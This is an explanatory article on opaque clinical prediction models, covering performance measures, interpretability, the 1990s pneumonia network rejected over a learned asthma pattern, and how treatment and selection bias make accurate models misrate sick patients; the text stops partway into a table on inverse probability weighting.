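# Deploying opaque clinical prediction models: hidden errors, transparency and the developer's decision

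## What is a clinical prediction model, and what makes one opaque?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as having cancer or dying within 30 days. Hospitals use these estimates to decide who gets attention first, who needs intensive care and who can go home. Some models are opaque, meaning that the people who rely on them cannot tell how the predictions are made. Some have also given low risk scores to patients in serious danger. One model from the 1990s, for example, rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Whoever builds such a model has to decide whether it is fit for use, often without knowing what other mistakes it contains.

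### From a patient's data to an action

The inputs come from the medical record and can include age, diagnoses, blood pressure, laboratory results, drugs and sometimes an image or a heart tracing. The calculation may be a regression formula, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, or a machine-learning program with far more parts. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the term "clinical prediction model" to both. The output is a probability, or a score that stands in for one. Some models run once, at a decision point such as admission, while others run all day. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product, recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes to warn of sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection).

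To use a predicted probability, someone has to choose a decision threshold and attach an action to it, such as paging a nurse or admitting the patient. Van Calster and colleagues work through this choice for ADNEX, a model that estimates before an operation how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The usual threshold is 10%. Women at or above it get extensive surgery, and women below it get a more conservative operation. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine needless extensive operations for every one that removes a cancer, which treats the benefit of extensive surgery on a malignant tumour as nine times the harm of the same surgery on a benign one. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5% (19 needless operations per cancer) to 40% (three for every two cancers).

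So the threshold is a medical judgement about harms, and reasonable people set it differently. It can even vary between patients at the same clinic. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* gives the example of psychiatric referral, where a clinician might use a higher threshold for someone with strong social support.

The action also determines which mistakes are dangerous. If a high score triggers an extra check, a patient with a wrongly low score still gets ordinary care. If a low score means a patient is sent home, the same error removes care the patient would otherwise have had.

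### Measuring performance: a worked example

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will die. The model flags 200 patients, and 70 of those die.

| | Die | Survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 70 of 200, or 35%. Sensitivity is below 100% because the model did not flag 30 of the patients who died. Positive predictive value matters to the nurse who answers the alerts, because 130 of the 200 are for patients who survive. Lowering the threshold will usually catch more of the deaths but also cause more false alarms.

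Positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is. If this model were used on a ward where only 10 in every 1,000 patients die, with the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms among survivors, it would flag 7 of the 10 patients who die and about 143 of the 990 who survive. Its positive predictive value would fall from 35% to under 5%.

The AUC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived in which the patient who died had the higher score. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. In the table above, there are 90,000 such pairs. The model flagged only the patient who died in 53,900 of them and only the survivor in 3,900. In the remaining 32,200 it flagged both or neither, so the order depends on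 their exact scores. The AUC could therefore lie anywhere between about 0.60 and 0.96. A hospital that knows only the AUC, in turn, cannot tell how many deaths the model will miss at the threshold in use.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether they are the right size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery. Calibration measures whether the probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Among patients to whom a model assigns a 30% risk, about 30% should have the outcome. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

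Calibration comes in degrees, and a model that is well calibrated overall can still be badly wrong for some patients. A model might estimate a 10% risk of death for each of 100 patients, of whom 10 die. That estimate is correct on average even if all 10 deaths are among 20 patients who share an illness, whose true risk was 50%, while the other 80 were in no danger. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration "strong" only if the model is right for every combination of inputs, which they regard as practically unachievable. Developers can at least draw separate calibration plots for subgroups, but they have to think of the right subgroups to find such errors.

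None of these figures shows that a hospital should use the model. To judge that, Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure that weighs the two kinds of error, most commonly net benefit, which is the number of true alarms minus the number of false alarms weighted by the harm they do. If the hospital accepts nine false alarms for each death it catches, each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a true one, and the invented model scores 70 − 130/9, or about 56 per 1,000 patients. This is better than flagging nobody or flagging everybody (100 − 900/9), which both score 0. If staff would accept only one false alarm per death, the same 200 flags score 70 − 130 = −60, and the hospital would be better off ignoring them.

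### The parties to a deployment

The developer is the research team or company that builds the model and chooses the data and the outcome to predict. The hospital adopts the model, sets the threshold for an alert and decides what happens after an alert. The clinician sees a number or a warning and has to act on it or overrule it. The patient bears the consequences and may never learn that a model was involved.

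These roles can overlap. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), four US health systems tuned a commercial model to their own past patients before using it, and so did part of the developer's work.

The regulator decides what a developer must show before selling a model and what it must disclose. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees some of this software as medical devices, while the law exempts the rest. According to *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, one condition for exemption is that the software should let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on it. Opacity can therefore affect whether a product is exempt. The urgency of the prediction also matters. *The FDA's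 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, an interpretation of the rules by the consultancy Hardian Health, quotes the agency as keeping oversight of software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours.

### Complexity, secrecy and neglect

A model is always opaque to a particular person, and a formula that its developer knows well may be opaque to a clinician. Models are opaque for three common reasons, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

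**Complexity.** A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums and may contain millions of weights. No one can follow the whole calculation, even though anyone with access can read each weight. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) adopts a distinction between two things experts cannot explain about such a network: how the training data produced its weights, and why a given input leads to a given output. The network's designers cannot explain them either. Publishing the weights would help very little. The remedy is to build a simpler model or, if that isn't possible, to test the complicated one much more thoroughly.

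**Secrecy.** A model can be opaque because its owner keeps the calculation private, even if the calculation is simple. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts both proprietary functions and incomprehensible ones as black boxes. The first Epic Sepsis Model was a form of logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum that a statistician could check line by line if given the formula. Outsiders did not have the formula, although a company spokesperson said in a statement carried by the trade publication TechTarget that hospital administrators could see it in full on their own systems.

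If a model is opaque because its workings are kept secret, the remedy is disclosure, required by a contract or a rule. US developers of certified health-record software must currently supply details about the predictive tools that come with it, as the law firm Covington explains in *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The federal office for health technology (ASTP/ONC) has proposed a rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, that would abolish this "model card" requirement.

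**Neglect.** Sometimes the formula is simple and available, but nobody has examined it. The literature is too large for anyone to keep up with. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* reports a database search that found an average of 4,200 publications a week related to prediction modelling in early 2023, though the number of new models must be smaller. It describes many of the models as poorly executed, with samples that are too small and too little validation. According to Wong and colleagues, hospitals also commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. If Epic's spokesperson was right, a hospital whose administrators never opened the formula needed someone with the time, clinical knowledge and duty to examine it, which neither a disclosure law nor a simpler model would have provided.

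A model can be opaque for more than one of these reasons at once. Epic's second version replaced the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, so an outsider would now learn less from disclosure alone.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

A developer might respond to complexity in two quite different ways. One is to offer an interpretable model, whose whole calculation a person can read and check. It might be a short list of rules, or a score that adds two points for age over 80 and one for confusion and converts the total into a probability. If such a score took a point off for asthma, a doctor reading it could see that and ask why. Rudin describes these models as constrained in form, for example to use few variables or to give an estimate that can only rise as a certain measurement rises. She also says that no single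 definition fits every field. A model can be simple in form and still very hard to take in, as a sum of 300 terms would be.

The other is a post hoc explanation, a separate and approximate account of an opaque model's behaviour. The opaque model still makes the predictions. Hatherley and colleagues describe several methods. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. If the average risk is 10% and this patient's is 30%, it might attribute 14 points to age and 9 to low blood pressure, and subtract 3 for a normal oxygen level. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Partial dependence plots show how the model's predictions vary with one input across all the patients.

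Rudin objects that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would itself be an interpretable model, and the developer could use it instead of the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, the user does not know which 10% it doesn't match. Even an explanation that matched every output might use different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a secret program that US courts use to predict re-arrest. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. In that case, race would help to predict the scores even though COMPAS did not use it.

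This argument establishes that some error exists, but not that it is large enough to matter in a given use. Hatherley and colleagues add that human experts' explanations also often fail to reproduce how they reached their judgements, and doctors rely on them anyway. They cite a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the opaque model alone, because they were better at telling when to overrule it. But they also cite work showing that explanations can fail to reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation. That result is more worrying for a developer looking for hidden errors. A radiologist can compare the highlighted patch with the X-ray, but a developer who wants to know whether a model is wrong about some class of patients, without yet suspecting which, has nothing comparable to check the explanation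 against.

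## What happened with the pneumonia model of the 1990s?

The best-known case of developers refusing to use an opaque clinical model comes from the Cost-Effective HealthCare project. In the mid-1990s, it brought together pneumonia doctors at the University of Pittsburgh and machine-learning researchers there and at Carnegie Mellon University. The team trained a neural network to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death, then decided not to use it on patients. One member later said that they had found a dangerous mistake about asthma in a different model and could not tell what other mistakes the network contained.

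### Finding patients who could stay at home

Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion. The project aimed to identify patients who could safely recover at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues set out the plan in 1995 in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. A doctor who was unsure whether to admit a patient would consult the model, which would ideally need only a few findings and be simple enough to work out on paper. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients the model labelled "low risk".

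That target made overall accuracy a poor guide. When Ambrosino and colleagues had their program treat a missed death and a needless "high risk" label as equally bad, it classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but it labelled as low risk 422 of the 451 patients who died. They then made a missed death count 30 times as much. Accuracy fell to 45%, but the low-risk group now held 1,521 patients, of whom 15 died, which met the clinicians' target.

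The main comparison, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 23 states. About 11% of them died. Clinical experts chose 46 findings that might help predict death, including age, blood pressure, X-ray results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers built each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

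Every patient in the records had been in hospital, so nobody knew how any of them would have done at home. The findings were the most abnormal ones from the first 48 hours of the stay, which is more than a doctor would know when deciding whether to admit someone. The database treated missing findings as normal.

### How far ahead was the neural network?

Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods, which differed greatly in how much a person would have to read to check them.

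| Method | How it predicts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adds up weighted findings | 20 findings, 9 interaction terms |
| Logistic regression with findings chosen by a causal-discovery program | Adds up weighted findings | 9 findings, 10 parameters |
| Bayesian network | Uses probability tables for a few linked findings | 6 findings, 111 parameters |
| Simple Bayes | Combines the findings as if they were independent | 20 findings, 136 parameters |
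| Hierarchical mixture of experts | Blends the survival rates of four patient groups | 20 findings, 127 parameters |
| Rule learner | Takes a weighted vote among if–then rules | 35 to 44 findings, 90 to 427 rules |
| Neural network | Passes the findings through eight hidden units | 46 findings, about 600 weights |
| Nearest neighbours | Counts deaths among the 400 most similar past patients | 46 findings, all 9,847 training patients |

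The researchers measured each model's error rate as the share of patients who died among those it rated safest. Among the safest 30%, fewer than 1.5% died, whichever model was used. For shares from 10% to 60%, the eight models' error rates were always within one percentage point of each other. One point is not trivial when the error rates only reach about 3%, but no model differed significantly from logistic regression. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a future study would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to distinguish logistic regression from one of the other models.

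Caruana, who had worked on the 1997 comparison, returned to it in 2015 with Lou and other new co-authors in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They report that the network's AUC on these patients was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. The table they cite for this gives logistic regression an AUC of 0.843 but has no entry for the network. They report a much wider gap on a second dataset from the same project, with an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression.

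The wider gap matches the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where the network had an AUC of 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. Some of that gap seems to come from a bad regression. It had scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients, but did worse when trained on all 1,601. The researchers suggest that the way they chose its variables may explain the drop. A set of 35 if–then rules scored 0.851 on the same test, which was not significantly worse than the network. So on this dataset a developer could have replaced the network with a list of rules that fits on a page or two and lost only about 0.01 in AUC.

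### The asthma rule

The rule learner produced rules that a doctor could read one at a time. One rule labelled a patient high risk if systolic blood pressure was below 60. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that one night the program produced an unexpected rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

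The researchers took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients, admit them at once and sometimes send them straight to intensive care. The early help and extra care are probably why they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

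If that is right, the rule was correct about the patients in the database but dangerous for the decision the project was meant to support. The records showed how asthma patients did with fast, intensive treatment, but a doctor deciding whether to send one home needs to know how that patient would do without it. A model that scored asthma as protective could have led doctors to send these patients home without the care that was keeping them alive.

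The doctors' explanation is plausible, but it was a judgement they made in a meeting. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues stated that asthma patients usually went directly to intensive care. In his own account two years later, Caruana was more tentative, qualifying several of the steps with "probably" or "possibly". Neither account gives figures for how hospitals treated these patients.

### Why the team turned the network down

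The project planned a clinical trial in which a model would inform admission decisions. The network was a strong candidate because it was the most accurate, but the team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network had too.

They could have repaired it. Caruana and colleagues list three ways:

- retrain the network on patients without asthma
- remove asthma from its inputs
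- relabel every asthma patient in the training data as having died

Each of these fixes has a drawback. A network trained without asthma patients would have no basis for scoring them, so doctors would need a separate rule for them. Relabelling would get asthma patients admitted, but, as the authors note, it confuses the care a patient received with death, and the output would no longer be a probability of dying.

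Removing asthma from the inputs might not have worked. One of the other 45 findings was a count of how many diseases a patient had from a list of ten that included asthma. The other nine diseases were also inputs, so a network could in principle work out who had asthma by subtracting them from the count. Caruana now advises developers to keep such variables in the model, where people can see and correct what it has learned from them (Caruana, 2017, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, lecture slides).

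All three repairs, however, require knowing that asthma is the problem, and the team knew this only because a different program happened to print it out as a rule. Caruana and colleagues write that the team turned the network down because its lack of intelligibility made it hard to know what else needed fixing. They give the example that if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The network's accuracy made this worry worse, because a model that predicts better than the rules may do so by using patterns that the rules lack.

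The team therefore went forward only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, even where these had a lower AUC. Logistic regression had learned the same thing about asthma, but its asthma weight was a single visible number that someone could change from negative to zero or a positive value.

The doctors would have had to use their judgement to choose a new weight for asthma, because the records contained no asthma patients who had stayed at home. A weight of zero would treat asthma patients like anyone else with the same findings, which would still understate their risk if asthma is as dangerous as the doctors believed. People also correct only the patterns they notice, and a 2015 refit of the same data revealed suspicious patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain that the original project had missed.

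### What the retellings get wrong

The rule learner learned that asthma was good for pneumonia patients, and the team inferred that the neural network had learned the same. Nobody reports having seen the network make this mistake, although in the popular version of the story it did, and doctors caught it just in time. Caruana's confidence in the inference has varied. The wording is "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too" in the 2015 paper, "pretty sure" in his 2017 abstract, and "probably" in his slides from the same year.

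The inference is reasonable, since the network was trained on the same kind of data and logistic regression had also found the pattern. The team could have checked it by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and comparing the two risk estimates. Neither the 2015 account nor the 2017 abstract mentions such a test. Repeating it for all 46 findings would have taken little work and might have exposed other simple patterns, though not ones that depend on an unusual combination of findings.

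The pneumonia network never harmed anyone, because the team never used it on patients. It is an example of a risk that developers saw in advance, but is not evidence of how often opaque models injure people.

The project papers from the 1990s do not report the asthma rule or a decision to reject the network. Ambrosino and colleagues, and Cooper and colleagues in 1997, mention asthma only as one of the inputs. The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, does not report the rule or the decision either. The usual source for the story is the 2015 paper, which appeared about two decades after the events. Caruana is the only one of its authors who also worked on the 1997 comparison, so the account of what the team decided, and why, rests largely on one participant's memory.

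Papers from the time give some support to the account that the network's opacity was a concern. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues called its black-box nature a weakness. They wrote that it was difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it had learned, or to add medical knowledge that the training data lacked. In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) proposed explaining a network's prediction by finding the past patients whom the network treated as most similar, and argued that understanding such predictions is important in medicine. The details of the decision, such as who made it and whether anyone disagreed, are much less certain.

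### The assumption about home treatment

The 1997 paper does contain the asthma problem in a general form. Every patient in the database had been in hospital, so the models could only estimate the risk of dying with hospital care. To use these estimates to decide on home treatment, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption explicitly, and Ambrosino and colleagues had stated much the same one in 1995.

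The assumption is probably fine for many patients. A healthy 30-year-old with mild pneumonia may gain little from a hospital stay beyond what antibiotics at home would provide. But the assumption fails for patients whose risk is low because the hospital is treating them intensively. Asthma patients would be a clear example if the doctors' explanation is right. The authors did not name any group for whom the assumption might fail.

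The researchers thought the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but they rejected this as unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They instead proposed a randomized trial of the decision aid, in which only some clinicians would have access to the model's predictions. The result would favour the model if those clinicians' patients had rates of death and serious illness no higher than other patients' and more of them stayed at home.

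Such a trial measures what happens when a model changes people's care, which no test on past inpatients can do. It could still miss an error that affects a small group. Suppose each arm had 2,000 patients, of whom 60 had asthma, and bad advice raised the death rate of those 60 from 5% to 15%. That would add six deaths in an arm where about 220 would be expected anyway, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To find the error, the researchers would have to look at asthma patients separately, so they would already need to suspect a problem with that group. Clinicians might also overrule the model whenever it rated an asthma patient low-risk, which would protect the patients in the trial but leave the error in the model.

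### The 2005 results and the Pneumonia Severity Index

Cooper and colleagues also planned to use data that included people treated at home, and the 2005 paper did so. It covered 2,287 patients from five medical institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia, between 1991 and 1994. The models predicted a "dire outcome", defined as death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. Of the 686 test patients, 79 had a dire outcome.

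The best model was a more elaborate neural network than the one from 1997. It averaged the outputs of ten networks, each with 15,104 weights. During training, these networks also learned to predict related quantities, such as length of stay and hospital costs, which was meant to help them recognize how ill a patient was.

The researchers then asked what would have happened if doctors had followed the network's advice. They would have sent 394 of the 686 patients home, five of whom (1.3%) had a dire outcome. The doctors actually treated 280 patients at home, five of whom (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The difference in rates is not statistically significant, but following the network's advice would have cut admissions from 59% of patients to 43%. Cooper and colleagues estimated savings of about $1.5 billion a year across emergency-department patients in the United States.

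The estimated savings depend on 132 patients whom doctors admitted but the network would have sent home. The researchers assumed, as in 1997, that these patients would have had the same outcomes at home. They argued that the assumption was safer here because the network recommended home treatment only for patients at very low predicted risk. That argument is weak if the predicted risk is itself too low, as it would be for a patient who looked safe because of hospital treatment. Their figures also imply that three of the 132 (2.3%) had a dire outcome even with hospital care. Three patients are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the rate is slightly higher than the average for the patients the network would have sent home.

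The network's advice might also have helped some patients. Doctors had treated 18 patients at home whom the network would have recommended admitting, and three of them had a dire outcome.

The network's 196 inputs included asthma and any admission to intensive care for asthma in the past year. Neither is a variable in the 35 rules or the logistic regression. So on this dataset, reading the simpler models would not have revealed an asthma problem in the network, if it had one. The authors do not discuss the possibility of such a problem. They conclude that even small gains in accuracy could bring large benefits and that developers should seek the best predictive performance they can get. This seems at odds with the story that the team had given up accuracy for safety, although a paper about potential savings does not commit anyone to using the network.

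Doctors got a simpler tool, the Pneumonia Severity Index, which Fine, a physician on the project, and others published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. It is based on a logistic regression and estimates a patient's risk of death within 30 days from 20 facts about the patient. Fine's group built it on data from 78 US hospitals, probably the same 78 as in the project's first dataset. Cooper and colleagues report that the index also predicted deaths well among the 2,287 later patients.

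They also cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which some clinicians could see the output of a mortality model, which they do not name. Hospitals used fewer resources on those clinicians' patients, with no adverse effect on the patients' well-being. The trial was similar to the one proposed in the 1997 paper, but it tested a whole treatment pathway, so the result may not be due to the model alone.

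## Why can an accurate model rate the sickest patients as safe?

A clinical prediction model learns from what happened to past patients, which depended partly on how doctors treated them. If a treatment works well and nearly everyone with a certain illness gets it, few of them die, and the model predicts a low risk for the next patient with that illness. That prediction is accurate as long as the patient is treated the same way. It can be badly wrong if a doctor takes it as a reason to withhold the treatment.

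### Two risks for the same patient

Let x stand for a patient's data, such as age, diagnoses and test results. A model trained on hospital records estimates the risk under usual care:

P(death | x)

This is the share of patients with data x who died, given whatever care they received. A doctor who is thinking of sending a patient home needs a different quantity, the risk without treatment:

P(death if sent home | x)

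This is the share who would die if doctors sent all such patients home. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call it a "potential risk" because it is the risk under a choice that doctors may not have made.

The risk of death without treatment equals the risk under usual care plus the product of the share of such patients who got the treatment and the fraction of those treated whose deaths it prevented. So the two risks are the same only if no such patient got the treatment, or if it prevented no deaths on balance. The gap is widest when an effective treatment reaches almost everyone, and doctors try hardest to ensure this for the patients they consider most at risk.

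In an invented version of the asthma case, every pneumonia patient with asthma gets intensive hospital care, and 5% die. At home, 20% would die. Of the other patients, 11% die in hospital and 13% would die at home. The hospital sends home anyone whose predicted risk is below 6%.

| | Risk under usual care (the model's output) | Risk if sent home | Result of the 6% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 20% | Sent home |
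| No asthma | 11% | 13% | Admitted |

The model's predictions match the data exactly, and its calibration is even "strong" in Van Calster and colleagues' sense. But if the hospital follows the rule and sends 100 asthma patients home, 20 of them die instead of 5. Sending home 100 of the other patients would have caused two extra deaths rather than 15, so the rule selects the group most harmed by being sent home.

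The model's advice about asthma patients can also be worse if hospitals treated them more consistently in the past. Suppose hospitals had admitted only 90% of them, and the rest had stayed at home and died at the 20% rate. The risk under usual care would then be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%, and the rule would admit asthma patients. If hospitals had admitted more than about 93%, the predicted risk would fall below 6% and the rule would not admit them.

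The gap can be large in real data. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) studied 2,045 Dutch patients who started dialysis for kidney failure. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the estimated risk of dying within ten years was 43% if transplants continued as before and 59% to 62%, depending on the method, if nobody received one. The gap was smaller for 70-year-olds, fewer of whom got transplants. The researchers meant this as an illustration. They used only age and type of dialysis to predict death, and gave no margins of error.

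Treatment can also begin after the prediction. UK family doctors use QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, to help decide who should take statins. Its developers started with people who were not on statins but ignored whether they began taking them later. Someone may therefore have a low score because similar people later took statins. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, call this "treatment drop-in" and point out that offering treatment to people with high scores assumes the score is their risk without treatment. Their criticism of QRISK3 is based on how its developers handled statins, not on a count of people who missed out on them.

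### Selection: who is in the data

Many datasets contain only patients who received the treatment in question. According to van Geloven and colleagues, a systematic review found 58 studies that developed models to predict how patients would fare on ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, even though the stated primary aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

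Like the pneumonia records, such data include no untreated patients. Doctors also chose which patients to treat, often for reasons that nobody recorded. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, is based only on patients who had the surgery, but some people have suggested using it to help decide whether to operate.

Suppose 100 patients aged 85 have records that look alike. Surgeons judge 40 of them robust enough for an operation, and two of the 40 die (5%). The other 60 are too frail, and 25% of them would die if surgeons operated. Frailty is not in the records, so a model trained on the 40 gives all 100 a risk of 5%. If surgeons trusted the model and operated on everyone, 17 patients would die. Here the treatment adds to the risk instead of reducing it, but the model again gives very sick patients a risk that applies to other patients.

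Selective hospital admission can make an illness look protective even when neither the illness nor the treatment affects survival. Suppose 20% of patients with severe pneumonia die and 1% of those with mild pneumonia, wherever they are treated and whether or not they have asthma. Doctors admit every asthma patient as a precaution but admit other people only if their pneumonia is severe. If a fifth of the asthma patients have severe pneumonia, 4.8% of the asthma patients will die in hospital, compared with 20% of the other inpatients. A model without a good measure of severity would predict a risk of death about three quarters lower for patients with asthma.

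Van Geloven and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for models that predict a lower risk of death for obese heart patients than for thinner ones. Obesity is a major cause of heart problems, so when a heart patient is not obese, the problem is more likely to have another cause, which may be more dangerous. It would be a mistake to advise heart patients to gain weight.

The pneumonia project's doctors attributed the asthma rule to early arrival and intensive treatment. Early arrival could produce the pattern through selection, because more of the asthma patients would have had mild pneumonia at admission, while intensive treatment could produce it by saving lives. Sending a patient home would be much more dangerous if treatment were the reason, but it would be hard to tell from inpatient records alone how much each reason contributed.

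### Proxy targets: what the model predicts

A model can also go wrong when its developer lacks data on the outcome that matters and predicts a substitute, called a proxy target. Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra nursing support to its sickest patients, and the model's developer measures illness by healthcare costs. Two patients have equally serious diabetes and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other has no insurance, rarely sees a doctor and costs $3,000. The model predicts both costs exactly. If the programme accepts only patients with predicted costs above $10,000, it turns away the second patient, who is just as sick and gets too little care.

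A test of the model against actual costs would find no error. US health systems used a commercial algorithm that predicted costs in this way to choose patients for extra care.

The pneumonia project used something of a proxy even for death, which seems much harder to get wrong. Cooper and colleagues counted patients as alive if the hospital discharged or transferred them, or if they were still alive in hospital after 60 days. A patient who moved to a larger hospital and died there the next day would have counted as a survivor. If hospitals tended to transfer very sick patients with a particular illness, that illness would look safer than it was.

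### Why deleting a variable can fail

One possible repair for the pneumonia network was to delete asthma from its inputs and retrain it. In his 2017 abstract, Caruana claimed that removing such variables cannot solve the problem, but gave no measurements.

Deleting the asthma diagnosis from the model can fail because other variables carry much of the same information. Suppose the invented hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 with asthma and 900 without, and that 90 of the asthma patients and 9 of the others have an inhaler on their drug list. The developer deletes the diagnosis but leaves the drug list. The 99 patients with inhalers die at an average rate of 5.5% (90 at 5% and 9 at 11%), so the retrained model predicts a 5.5% risk for them, and the hospital still sends them home under the 6% rule. Of the 90 asthma patients among them, 18 die instead of 4 or 5. Deleting the diagnosis protects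 only the ten asthma patients without an inhaler.

The 46 findings in the pneumonia data included wheezing, chronic lung disease and a count of illnesses that included asthma. Wheezing is a weaker clue to asthma than an inhaler would be, so it would carry less of the pattern. But a flexible model such as a neural network can combine several weak clues. Readable models are affected too. Caruana and colleagues note that removing a variable and retraining the model changes the graphs for related variables. The asthma pattern might then show up as small shifts in several graphs, which a doctor would be less likely to notice than one graph labelled "asthma".

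Even if deleting the asthma variable worked perfectly and no other variable indicated asthma, the model would give everyone the average risk of 10.4%, about half of an asthma patient's 20% risk at home. An asthma patient who was also young and had normal blood pressure might still fall below 6%. Deleting the variable stops the model from using the misleading pattern, but gives it no information about how dangerous asthma is without treatment.

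### When risk under usual care is the right number

Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that uses predicted deaths to set prices and decide how much money to put aside. If the company covers 1,000 asthma patients with pneumonia, and hospitals keep treating them as before, it should expect 50 deaths. A forecast based on the 20% risk at home would be four times too high. Removing asthma from the model would also make the forecast too high, at about 104 deaths.

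A company had collected the pneumonia records mainly to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were. Risk under usual care suits that purpose too, because it indicates how many deaths to expect at a hospital that provides such care.

Some researchers dispute that models of this kind are unsuitable for clinical decisions. In a commentary on psychiatric prediction, in *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) call it an overstatement to say that any prediction model that isn't causal may be useless or even harmful. They argue that these models aim to predict a person's probability of an outcome, not to establish what would change it.

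They are right about what the models are for, but the probability alone is not enough for every decision. If a high score only prompts an extra check and nobody loses care because of a low score, a model of risk under usual care can help find patients who do badly despite current treatment. But a high score does not show that more aggressive treatment would help, as van Geloven and colleagues point out. And if doctors withdraw treatment because of a low score, the prediction no longer applies, because it was for patients receiving usual care.

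### Predicting risk under a specified treatment

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers choose in advance which treatment decision a model should support, then estimate the patient's risk under each option. Statisticians call this "prediction under interventions" or "counterfactual prediction". For pneumonia, the model would estimate each patient's risk of death if treated in hospital and if treated at home.

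Adding the treatment as another input and switching it from "yes" to "no" does not reliably show a patient's risk without the treatment. For example, PREDICT, a model built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and one of its inputs is whether the person takes blood pressure medication. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, and got a predicted risk of 15%. When they changed only the medication to "no", the predicted risk fell to 11%.

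The drug is very unlikely to be causing the extra risk. People who take it have often had high blood pressure for some time, and PREDICT has no input for an earlier diagnosis. The 11% is the risk for people who never needed the drug, not this woman's risk if she stopped taking it. A model trained only on people who don't take the drug would give about the same 11%, for the same reason.

To estimate the risk without treatment properly, a developer has to correct for how doctors chose whom to treat. One method is inverse probability weighting, which counts each untreated patient more heavily if similar patients usually got the treatment. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, some of whom doctors sent home:

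| Oxygen level | Patients | Sent home | Deaths at home | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
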